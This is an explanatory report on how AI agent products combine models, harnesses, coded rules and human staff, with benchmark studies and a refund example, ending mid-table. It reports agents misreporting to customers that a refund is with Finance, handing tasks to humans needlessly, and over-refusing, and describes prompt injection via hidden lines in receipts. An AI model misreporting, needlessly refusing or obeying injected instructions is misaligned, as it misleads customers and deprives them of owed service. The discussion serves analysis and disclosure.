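# Disclosing scaffolding, hard-coded rules and human fallbacks in AI agent products

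## The parts of an AI agent product and who needs to know about them

An AI agent product is a deployed service in which a language model takes actions through tools. The product includes all the software and people around the model. A tool is a function that the software runs in response to the model's output, such as a database lookup or a payment. Companies use these products to answer customers, write code, fill in web forms and process paperwork.

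The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two company definitions. OpenAI applies the word to systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic applies it to systems in which the language model directs its own process and tool use. Outsiders can usually observe the result that OpenAI's definition describes, but not the internal arrangement that Anthropic's describes.

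Engineers describe an agent's parts in terms of software. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness, which some engineers call scaffolding, is the code around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls, and determines when to retry, hand over or stop. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists a model, tools and instructions as the core components. Both works describe points where a person may have to approve something or take over, but neither counts that person as a component.

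### The path of one refund

A hypothetical online kitchen goods retailer handles refunds through a chat window. The software company that built the refund agent is its provider, and the retailer, which uses the agent to serve customers, is its deployer. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

The harness combines her message with the earlier conversation, descriptions of the available tools, and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's request. The harness may also screen the message. In the example refund agent that OpenAI describes for builders, small models check whether a message is relevant and safe, a moderation service screens it, and ordinary code applies length limits and blocklists. If a customer demands $1,000 and tells the agent to ignore its instructions, the customer gets a fixed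 line saying that the company cannot process the message. This is a scripted reply, which someone wrote in advance and the software sends when a rule is triggered. In a chat window, it can look the same as text the model wrote.

The next part is retrieval, which fetches documents or records and places them in the model's input. For the kettle, it fetches the order (price, delivery date, payment method) and the retailer's refund policy. Some products check the user's identity before this step. The retail task in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of business agents, requires a customer number and a PIN before the agent may look up an order, and forbids the agent from inferring either one.

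The model now proposes, in a fixed format, to refund $60 for order 1182 to the original card. No money has moved yet. Guo and colleagues stress that proposing an action is different from executing it, because the harness still has to validate the proposal and pass it on, or reject it.

Part of that validation is a hard-coded rule, a condition in ordinary code that allows, blocks or triggers an action regardless of the model's output. The invented retailer's rule allows refunds of up to $100 and sends larger ones to a clerk. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial from Amazon's cloud-computing business, builds a similar rule with a $1,000 limit, which allows a $500 request and blocks a $2,000 one. The tutorial sends both requests directly to the gateway that enforces the rule, without involving a model, so the test doesn't measure the judgement of any model that might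 later be used with the gateway.

The kettle falls under the retailer's limit, so the harness calls the payment tool and the customer gets her $60. For a $400 espresso machine, the harness would have stopped and placed the case in the clerk's queue. A hand-off is the moment when a task passes from software to a person. The clerk is a human fallback, meaning a person who approves, corrects or completes a task that the software does not finish alone. OpenAI advises builders to bring in a person when the agent has failed too many times or when an action carries high stakes, such as a large refund. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes one way to do this, in which the model chooses an action, such as cancelling an order, and the software waits for a person to approve or reject it before carrying it out. In an example from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using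 LLM Agents* (2026), a support agent with authority to refund $500 received a request for $899, opened a ticket for a billing administrator, and told the customer to expect the money within one business day.

A message like that is weak evidence that a hand-off took place. One task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) gives a support agent standing instructions never to tell customers that the company has denied a refund, and to say instead that the request is with Finance. An agent that obeys will say this even though nobody has sent Finance anything. The benchmark marks this reply as wrong, but a customer couldn't tell that it was false.

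### Why the same refund can have different causes

The customer with the cracked kettle receives $60 and a polite note, which could have happened in several ways. The model may have read the policy, weighed her complaint and proposed the payment. A hard-coded rule may pay every damage claim under $75 automatically, so that the model only wrote the note. Or a clerk may have read the complaint and approved the payment.

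A correct outcome can hide a model's mistake if a coded rule catches it. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) includes the trace of a simulated customer who returned a $989.70 tablet and wanted the refund on a Mastercard. The customer had paid by gift card, and store policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on file. Although the model had the policy in its input, it promised the Mastercard refund, asked the customer to confirm, and proposed the payment. A coded rule compared the destination with the order's payment history, blocked the refund and returned the reason to the model. The customer complained but accepted the gift card, the model submitted a corrected refund, and the benchmark scored the run as a full success. An auditor who looked only at completed refunds might credit the model with knowing the policy.

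The difference matters when a case comes up that nobody planned for. Suppose a customer wants to return a working kettle because its cord is too short, and the policy does not mention cords. If the model decides, the answer depends on how it interprets the policy, and may change with the customer's wording or from one attempt to the next. Uddin and colleagues measured this kind of inconsistency on 114 retail tasks, each attempted four times. A standard agent built on the model Kimi K2.5 succeeded in 57.5% of attempts, but succeeded all four times on only 24.6% of the tasks. Some of that variation may come from the simulated customer, which was also a language model, and newer models may be more consistent.

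An automatic rule, by contrast, pays nothing for a short cord, because no condition covers cords, and it pays every customer who types "damaged", honest or not. The clerk would probably settle the cord question sensibly and notice the tenth claim for a cracked kettle from one address. But a clerk can handle only so many cases a day. If returns triple after the holidays, a product that relies on clerks slows down unless its owner hires more, while one that relies on rules keeps paying at the same speed.

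A clerk's involvement also doesn't prove that the software could go no further. Uddin and colleagues examined failed runs and found many in which the agent looked up the right records, met an obstacle such as a payment restriction, and transferred the customer to human support even though the policy allowed another way to finish the task.

The name of the underlying model provides little of this information. *Policy Cards* (2025) points out that agents built on the same model can behave differently under different operating constraints. A retailer that raised its limit from $100 to $1,000, for example, would create new risks without changing the model.

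### Five levels of autonomy, and the staff they leave out

The best-known scale for grading agents by independence is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines five levels by the role that remains for the user. Such scales are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels for rating risk inside companies, traces them to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work.

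| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | The whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent both plan and carry out tasks | Editing the plan, taking over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Giving feedback and requesting changes, possibly without a way to take over |
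| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets a blocker or a consequential action | Approving, rejecting, supplying passwords |
| 5 | Observer | The agent plans and does everything | Reading logs, using an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent has a low level if it must consult its user before every step, and a simple agent can have a high level if its task is narrow. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 products and found that one product can span several levels.

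The scale was made for designing the exchange between an agent and its user, and it works well for that, but an outsider cannot use it to learn how much human work a product contains. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, and autonomy as how far the agent is designed to operate without that user. The kettle customer asks once and then waits, which puts the refund agent at or near level 5. If the provider employed a clerk to read every request and press the payment button, the customer would still ask once and wait, so the level would stay the same.

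The test that Feng and colleagues propose has the same gap. An agent first attempts a set of tasks without help from a standby user. If it reaches a chosen success threshold, it counts as level 5. If it fails, the user helps a little more in each round until it passes, and a log of that help determines its level. The log would not include help from the provider's own staff. An evaluator could close the gap by running the software without access to those staff.

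For an outsider, then, autonomy has to mean how far the product completes tasks without decisions or labour from any person. It does not imply will or consciousness.

### The outsiders and their decisions

People outside the provider need this knowledge for different purposes.

| Outsider | Decision | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whether to rely on the product, and when to step in or ask for a person | The customer waits for her $60 or disputes the charge with her bank |
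| Person the agent contacts | Whether to believe and answer a message | A courier's dispatcher gets an email asking for delivery records |
| Business customer | Whether to buy, what limits to set, how many staff to keep | The retailer decides whether it can do without its refund desk |
| Independent evaluator | What to test, and how far the results carry over | A researcher asks whether test requests meet the same rules and clerks as real ones |
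| Regulator | Whether a firm broke the law, and who must repair the fault | An official traces a run of wrongful refusals to an outdated policy document |
| Investor | Whether costs will rise with sales | A fund asks whether twice the refunds will need twice the clerks |

Lassiter and Bent cite an experiment in which participants were unsure what an agent could do and what their own role was, and some misunderstood when they had to take over. The people an agent contacts start with less information than its users, since they did not choose the product and may not know that software wrote to them. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing this by default for 21 of the 30 products they studied.

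A business customer carries legal risk for parts it did not build. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), makes a firm responsible for its AI agent as it is for an employee, even when another company designed or supplied the agent. Its example is a refund agent that sometimes fails to account for an extended returns period. The CMA expects the firm to notice this through regular review and to refine the prompts or workflows quickly. The firm can do that only if it knows whether the fault lies in the system prompt, the retrieved policy or a coded rule.

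Access is a problem for evaluators and regulators. According to *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), the question for auditors and oversight bodies is whether they can reconstruct what a system did without privileged access to the vendor. The paper adds that individuals usually lack the audit functions that institutions maintain.

One document is unlikely to serve all six groups. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on policy. System cards are public reports in which developers describe how they built, tested and safeguarded a model or product. Only 29% of the users knew of or had used them, compared with 73% of the builders. Users' needs also depended on the task. When asked to choose the three most useful kinds of information, 12% of users picked limits on what the system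 should be used for if the task was low-stakes, and 44% did if it was a health question. The policy group was small and came mostly through the researchers' own contacts, so its answers are weaker evidence than the users' answers.

The six decisions have different stakes, but they all depend on knowing who or what did the work and what happens when a part fails. Any disclosure can be tested by checking whether it covers both. "AI-powered refunds" covers neither. The invented retailer could cover both in a few lines. The model proposes refunds and code pays those up to $100 without human review. A clerk decides the rest on weekdays. If the order database is down, the customer gets a scripted reply, no payment goes out, and the request waits for the clerk.

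## The orchestration code around the model

A harness sends the model its input, acts on the output, and repeats this until the task ends. A refund may take a handful of these cycles, while a programming task can take more than a hundred. The code behind the loop is large. In *Doc2Harness*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models build coding harnesses from a specification that merged the user documentation of twelve existing products, and a typical harness was about 16,000 lines long.

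### The loop, step by step

The orchestration code starts each cycle by building the context, the text that the model will receive. It can list every tool there or save space by hiding the tools behind a search function. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested this on medical tasks such as calculating risk scores from patient records. The model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found the tools it needed but then called them by name, although the harness accepted calls only through a wrapper function. The harness therefore rejected calls in 95 of 96 attempts at the calculation tasks. The average score stayed the same, but the model used three times as many tokens, the text fragments that AI companies use to measure and price usage.

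The harness then calls the model, usually with a limit on the length of the reply. When a reply hits the limit, the harness can prompt the model to continue or treat the fragment as final. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, observed both while testing the model Qwen3.8-27B on bug fixes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, hit its limit in 52 attempts and prompted the model to continue. OpenCode, an open-source alternative, has no such step, and 34 of its attempts ended with a cut-off reply. All but one of those failed.

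The harness next parses the reply to extract an answer or a requested action. If the required text format is strict, a sound answer can fail. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) connected a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw to 350 bug-fixing tasks in two ways. In the bare version, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a listing of altered lines with exact line numbers and surrounding text. The scoring software could not apply 69% of these patches, and the agent solved 19.3% of the tasks. In the full version, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark software worked out what had changed. The same model in the same harness solved 71.2% of the tasks this way.

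If the reply requests an action, the harness runs the matching tool. Developers choose which tools a harness offers and what to call them, and these choices suit some models better than others. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) inspected 261 runs of Qwen3.8-27B in each of two harnesses, Goose and OpenCode. In Goose, the model requested a tool that did not exist 69 times, and 68 of those requests were for a file reader. Goose is designed for models to read text files through a general command line, as other models did. OpenCode offers a file reader, and the model never requested a missing tool there.

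Tools also fail, so the harness needs a policy on what to tell the model and whether to try again. Suppose the payment service sends the customer the $60 for the cracked kettle, but its confirmation gets lost. If the harness retries automatically, it may pay the customer twice, unless the payment service recognises the repeated request. But never retrying will leave other customers unpaid after a brief network fault.

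As the exchange grows, it approaches the maximum length the model can accept. The harness can then stop, drop old material or have a model summarise it. Wang and colleagues switched off summarising in a harness they had built for such tests, with a limit of 65,536 tokens per request. The history outgrew the limit in 67 of 72 attempts by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at hospital administration tasks in a web browser, and the success rate fell from 44% to about 5%. Compressing the history can also cause problems. Yao and colleagues inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the Nanobot harness, and in 38 of them the harness replaced a tool's result with a short notice before the model had seen the result. In one case the model kept rereading small pieces of source code and began its repair only at the 46th request.

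Some harnesses have the work checked before delivering it, but the check can miss errors. In one task, an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna in the Hermes harness had to collect documents from several participants. It downloaded one participant's revised résumé but overlooked a declaration that was still valid, so it recorded the declaration as missing and sent the participant an unnecessary reminder. A later check of the downloaded files found nothing wrong because it did not compare them with what the participant had sent. Verification errors were the most common of the six kinds that Yao and colleagues counted.

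After each cycle, the harness either continues or stops, and limits on steps and time determine how an unfinished task ends. On the medical calculation tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 attempts under the ZeroClaw harness, but usually delivered an answer under Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Wang and colleagues found that this was typical of calculation and record-search tasks. Harnesses differed by up to 54 percentage points in how often they produced an answer. On questions that every harness answered, average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 in eight of ten comparisons. If a run produces no answer, a customer waiting on a refund could get silence, a scripted reply or a hand-off, depending on what the provider programmed.

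Guo and colleagues divide the harness into six components. Wang and colleagues need only three procedures, which they call C, U and T. Let s be the state, which includes the history, files, any plan, the condition of the outside systems and the remaining budget. For a task x and a model π, the harness repeats three lines as long as T(s) = 0:

- c = C(s). The harness builds the context c from the state.
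- a ~ π(· | c). The model produces a response a, drawn from the range of responses it might give to that context.
- (o, s′) ~ U(· | s, a; x). The harness carries out the response, collects the resulting observation o and updates the state to s′.

T is the stopping rule, and the agent is the model and harness together. U includes parsing, tool calls, error handling, compression, checks and the invented retailer's $100 limit. The three lines would stay the same if a clerk carried out part of U by hand, so a description of the loop cannot show how much of the work is automatic unless it also states who or what performs each part.

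### Whether the harness matters more than the model

Rombaut (2026) points out in *Inside the Scaffold* that comparing two agents with different models cannot show whether the model or the harness caused a difference in behaviour. Researchers have started to separate the two effects by holding one component fixed and changing the other.

The strongest claim for the harness comes from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which argues that on long tasks, among models of similar ability, the harness often determines performance more than the model does. Many of its cases come from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software and automatic tests score the fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro under a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% under Claude Code. Six leading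 models differed by only 4.9 points when all ran under SEAL. On a smaller set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% under one harness and 34% under another. The web company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2 and reported that its success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such cases cannot isolate a cause, because different teams built the harnesses with different budgets. They therefore tested three models with three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The minimal harness kept the whole history, returned raw error messages and never retried a failed tool. The improved harness compressed the history, offered fewer tools and retried certain failures up to three times. The full harness added checks after each step, detection of repeated actions and a way to roll back to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage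 of tasks solved.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Moving from the minimal to the full harness added 8.5 to 13 points to the score, while changing the model within one harness moved it by 5 points at most. When the researchers compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses, the models' ranking reversed in six of nine comparisons.

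This design favours finding that the harness matters more than the model, because Zhang and colleagues picked models that scored within a point of each other on a public leaderboard but built deliberately different harnesses, one of them without most of the usual machinery. Three of the six reversals also depend on a gap of half a point, which amounts to one task in one of the two runs. The experiment is good evidence that leaving out retries, compression and checks hurts performance a lot, but weaker evidence about the choice between two finished products.

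Two larger studies compared harnesses that people actually use. Zheng and colleagues ran seven harnesses with three models on their 350 tasks, three times each. The gap between the best and worst harness was 10.2 points with two of the models and 24.3 points with the third, Qwen 3.6-flash. Much of the gap comes from GenericAgent, a very cheap harness that finished last with every model, and a modified version of it that finished second to last. Without those two, the gaps shrink to 4.4, 5.6 and 10.3 points.

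Yao and colleagues tested seven harnesses with ten models on 274 general tasks, covering office work as well as software. Scores were out of 100, with partial credit for unfinished work. The gap between harnesses was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B, the model that repeatedly requested a file reader from Goose. No harness was best for all ten models. They ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

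### Swapping the harness or running it again

Language models give different answers to the same input, so an agent's score varies from run to run. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the scores from ten runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. Many published gains from changing the harness are smaller than that, so Liu and Han asked whether swapping the harness changes results more than rerunning the same one.

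The study ran seven models in three finished harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted a larger set with 445 scorable tasks. Every model had at least one repeat run. The agents had no internet access, because in early trials 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix from GitHub.

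On the hard tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome, from pass to fail or the reverse, for a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also changed 13% of outcomes, and changing the model changed 26%. Each harness scored highest with some models, and the averages over all seven models did not differ detectably. Even a large difference can go undetected with 45 tasks, so the results from the larger set matter more here. On that set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. For single models, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

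Comparing harnesses on a single run can mislead. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempted the larger set twice in each harness. The first time, only 0.2 points separated the best harness from the worst. The second time, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant on its own. Averaged over both attempts, the lead shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

There were two exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points, probably in part because of the cut-off replies. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. A buyer who saw only one of these results would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how OpenCode performs with the other model.

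Costs varied more than success rates. For some models the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much. With that model, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan under Claude Code and 1.36 yuan under OpenCode, and the extra spending brought no detectable gain in solved tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) similarly found that the choice of harness changed token costs by a factor of up to 40 but success rates by at most 8 points.

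These results contradict the idea that the harness generally matters more than the model, at least for finished coding products. A harness can still fail a large share of the tasks if it lacks basic machinery or collects the model's output badly. Some combinations of model and harness also work much better or worse than expected from either part alone, and the harness can multiply the cost. Custom-built products such as a refund agent may be more exposed to these problems than Claude Code or OpenCode, which have many users to report faults, but none of these studies tested that.

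It is also unclear whether harnesses will matter less as models improve. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model that Liu and Han ran in all three harnesses, solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hard tasks in each. Zhang and colleagues argue that harnesses will not matter less. They note that developers have redesigned harness components for better models instead of removing them, and argue that recovery from errors depends on feedback that only the harness can supply. Yao and colleagues' data give this some support, since GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score of the ten models but the share of tasks it completed in full still varied by 9 points between harnesses.

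### Dividing the variance

The disagreement is partly about arithmetic. Variance, the average squared distance of scores from their mean, measures how spread out the scores are. When researchers test several models with several harnesses, they can divide the variance into parts due to the model, the harness and their interaction, meaning how well a particular model suits a particular harness. The invented example below has two models and two harnesses.

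| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Model B | 64 | 62 | 63 |
| Average | 62 | 66 | 64 |

The four scores differ from the overall mean of 64 by −4, +6, 0 and −2 points. The squared differences are 16, 36, 0 and 4, and their average, 14, is the total variance.

The model averages, 65 and 63, are each 1 point from the mean of 64, so the model's part is 1² = 1. The harness averages, 62 and 66, are each 2 points from the mean, so the harness's part is 2² = 4. If these two effects simply added up, model A under harness 1 would score 64 + 1 − 2 = 63, but it scores 60, 3 points lower. The other three scores also differ from their expected values by 3 points, up or down, so the interaction's part is 3² = 9. The three parts add up to 14.

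The interaction between model and harness is the largest part here, so the ranking depends on the harness. Model B wins by 4 points under harness 1, and model A wins by 8 points under harness 2. Running every model in one standard harness would give a fair ranking, but only for that harness. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a grid of at least two models and two harnesses.

Their headline figure of 7.8 is the average variance between harnesses for a fixed model divided by the average variance between models for a fixed harness. Wang and colleagues prove that both averages include the interaction between harness and model. In the invented example, the harness contributes 4, the model 1 and the interaction 9, so the averages are 13 (4 + 9) and 10 (1 + 9). The ratio is only 1.3, although the harness contributes four times as much as the model. The ratio alone doesn't show how large the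 interaction is, so a report should give the harness, model and interaction parts separately.

The same division attributes about 88% of the variance in the nine scores in Zhang and colleagues' table to the harness, 3% to the model and just under 10% to the interaction. Wang and colleagues got almost the reverse from five models and five finished harnesses on 107 medical tasks. The model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and differences between repeated runs for the remaining 18%. On questions about long patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%.

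Both results can be right, because the shares depend on which models and harnesses each study tested. Zhang and colleagues used three nearly equal models and one deliberately weak harness, while Wang and colleagues used models of very different strength and finished harnesses. A claim that "the harness explains most of the performance" means little without a list of the models and harnesses compared.

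### How often harnesses change

A harness can change while the product's name and the model stay the same. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted releases of five open-source coding harnesses between March 2025 and February 2026. The slowest, OpenHands CLI, averaged 1.5 releases a week and the fastest, OpenCode, averaged 18. Two ordinary developer tools, VS Code and GitHub CLI, averaged 0.8 and 0.6. Most of the coding harnesses update themselves or press users to update.

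The researchers tested the effect of the updates by running 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness with the same model. Each release attempted 50 bug fixes twice. The success rate varied between 23% and 39%, peaking early and showing no significant trend. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. Fifty tasks are too few to distinguish neighbouring releases that differ by a few points, but would probably have revealed a large and steady improvement over 35 releases.

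One release, made a day after the previous one, increased token use by 52% and left the success rate at 26%. Developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool results to the model. Every change had passed the project's automatic tests, which check whether the code runs but do not measure how well the agent performs. Users who noticed such declines usually blamed the model.

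These figures do not cover customer-service products, which may change less often than coding tools. Even so, a description of a harness needs a version number and a date, or readers cannot know whether it still applies. Version records can also help outsiders check a provider's statements later.

### A disclosure form for harnesses

Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent benchmark result come with a Harness Card, a seven-part form. The last column shows what the entries would be for their own full harness.

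| Part | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs and how isolated it is; access to files and the network; time limits per task and per step; maximum number of steps; how the evaluation starts | Isolated container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tool | List of tools; style of their descriptions; how the harness selects them; format of error messages; which errors trigger a retry; whether the model can see each tool or some work in the background | Only relevant tools, short descriptions, structured error messages |
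| Context | Maximum length; order of the material; summarising and compression; retrieval method; memory that persists between tasks; reuse of stored input | 32,000 tokens, summaries of older steps, keyword search that returns five earlier steps |
| Scheduling | Structure of the loop; rules for stopping, retrying, escalating, delegating and rolling back | Three attempts with growing pauses, rollback by up to three saved states |
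| Observability | Logs, traces, saved states and records of checks; whether anyone can audit a failure afterwards | Full logs, last ten saved states |
| Verification | How the harness parses output; format checks; self-checks; tests; detection of unusual behaviour; final check of the result | Self-check at each step, full check of the output |
| Governance | Permissions; lists of allowed and forbidden actions; limits on effects outside the system; handling of passwords and keys; points where a person must approve | Mainly a list of allowed tools |

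A short label may not be enough to fill in a field, so a useful entry describes what the harness allows and when. Ge and colleagues found that the same word can mean different things in different harnesses. In Claude Code, "plan" is a read-only mode. Aider, another coding tool, splits the work between one model role that proposes changes and another that edits the files.

The card is meant to help researchers compare models, but the invented kitchen goods retailer wants to know what a refund agent will do with its money and its customers. The Governance fields matter most to the retailer because they cover which systems the agent can change, up to what amount, and where a person must approve. The rules for stopping, retrying and escalating are the next most important, because they determine whether a customer whose request gets stuck is paid twice, gets no reply or reaches a clerk. The retailer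 also needs to know whether anything checks a refund against the order before the money is sent.

Some of the more technical fields matter too. Background tools could include a rule that pays small claims automatically, without involving the model. Memory that persists between tasks could carry one customer's details into another customer's conversation. In a long complaint, the summarising policy may drop an early detail, such as the delivery date, from the model's input. If nobody can audit a failed case, the retailer will struggle to meet the CMA's expectation that firms notice faults and correct them quickly. The retailer can probably ignore the style of tool descriptions and the order of the material. The reuse of stored input matters if the retailer pays by the token, since providers charge less for text they have already processed.

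The card also omits information a buyer needs. It has no field for the harness's version or for notice of changes. It covers the points where a person must approve an action, but not how many cases staff complete themselves or when those staff are available.

### What a benchmark score tells a buyer

Suppose the provider of the refund agent advertises that its model solves 80% of the tasks in a public benchmark. Whoever ran that benchmark probably used a different harness, with other tools, other time limits and no $100 rule. The score does not show how often the refund agent's harness will cut off a reply, lose part of the history or stop without an answer. Even a correct score can therefore differ greatly from the performance a buyer gets. In the study by Yao and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 under OpenCode and 25.9 under Goose on the same tasks.

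The score still has some value. In Liu and Han's test, changing the model altered twice as many outcomes as changing the harness, and in the medical tasks the model explained most of the variance. A model that is far ahead of another on similar work will probably stay ahead in a different harness. But a lead of 3 or 4 points is a poor reason to choose a product, because a different harness or another run could reverse it.

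The retailer would learn more by running its own past refund cases through the exact version on sale, with the same rules and limits, and then running them again. Liu and Han calculate that about 445 bug-fixing tasks are enough to detect a difference of 5 points four times out of five, while 45 tasks would detect a difference of 13 points only about half the time. Refund cases may vary more or less than bug fixes, so these numbers are a rough guide to how many cases the retailer needs. The trial would also need a test copy of the payment system, so that no customer receives a second refund, and a log of every case the provider's staff intervened in.

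## Retrieved material, hard-coded rules and switches between models

A trial on past refund cases can show the kitchen goods retailer how often the agent fails, but often not why. Even with the same main model and loop, the agent can give a different answer because the software retrieved a different document, a rule in ordinary code blocked an action, or another model handled the request.

### How retrieval works and how it fails

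Before any customer writes, the software prepares for retrieval by splitting the retailer's policy documents into passages and building a searchable index of them. A keyword index records which words occur in each passage. Many products instead use a model to convert each passage into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

When the customer reports her cracked kettle, the software searches the index with her message or a query the model writes. It ranks the passages by how well they match and keeps the best few. The harness then inserts those into the model's input, next to the conversation. The model does not receive the other passages.

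Each retrieval step can lose text that the answer needs. If indexing separates a rule from its exception, the search may return only the rule. A keyword search for "cracked" can miss a section about goods damaged in transit. A ranking step that keeps only two passages drops the third, even when the answer depends on it. The model may then refuse, ask a question, or state a plausible policy that the retailer does not have.

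Retrieved text can also be out of date. If nobody rebuilds the index after the retailer extends its returns period, the model will apply the old deadline and refuse valid returns. The customer can't tell whether the model misread the current policy or was given the old one.

Retrieved material can contain planted instructions, and a model may follow them as if they came from the developer, a security weakness known as prompt injection. A customer could attach a receipt with a hidden line telling the agent to approve a full refund, or put the line in a product review that the agent searches. Such weaknesses are publicly documented for only two of the 30 products in the index by Staufer and colleagues, according to the University of Cambridge's summary, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, but the other 28 may be just as vulnerable.

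### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In an early dispute over a chatbot, the chatbot's answer contradicted a web page it linked to. In November 2022, after Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. On the linked page, the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within days, but the airline did not pay. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had given "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

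The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

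The decision does not establish what went wrong in the software. Rivers wrote that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, so he described chatbots generally as automated systems. He also wrote that both sides implicitly agreed that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's note on the case, points out that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI.

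A language model may have invented the 90-day rule, retrieval may have supplied an old version of the policy, or an employee may have written the reply in advance and got it wrong. The airline's liability did not depend on the cause, but the repair does. Someone can correct a scripted reply in minutes, while an old document has to be replaced in the index. If the model invented the rule, correcting one answer is not enough, because the model may repeat the rule in different words.

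### Five ways to give a bank's agent its rules

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment that tested what happens when an agent has to search for a policy instead of having all of it in its input. The experiment used a simulated retail bank with a 40-section operations manual. Most of the rules that matter paraphrase EU law, such as the right to withdraw from a consumer loan within 14 days. The agent had six tools for looking things up and thirteen for actions such as refunding a fee or blocking a card.

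The 156 test cases came from 39 situations, each written in two wordings, with and without pressure from an impatient customer. The customer always sent two messages, and the second asked for an exception if the right answer was to refuse. A program then checked the agent's recorded actions and messages. It counted a violation when the agent did or disclosed something forbidden, and an over-refusal when the agent left out a required action. It counted a case with neither as correct.

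Four open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers, attempted every case in five harnesses:

- **Pipeline:** ordinary code runs all the relevant lookups first, and the model then returns a list of actions and a message.
- **Tool loop:** the model calls one tool at a time, with the whole manual in its system prompt.
- **Policy by search:** the same loop without the manual in the prompt. The model can search it, and each search returns the two sections that best match the query's keywords.
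- **Long memory:** the tool loop plus 80 harmless entries of customer history.
- **Reviewer:** the tool loop plus a second call to the same model, which approves or blocks every account change and every message.

The table gives the percentage of correct cases, with 156 cases behind each figure for a single model.

| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Policy by search | Long memory | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
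| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.5 | 84.6 | 89.7 | 85.9 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
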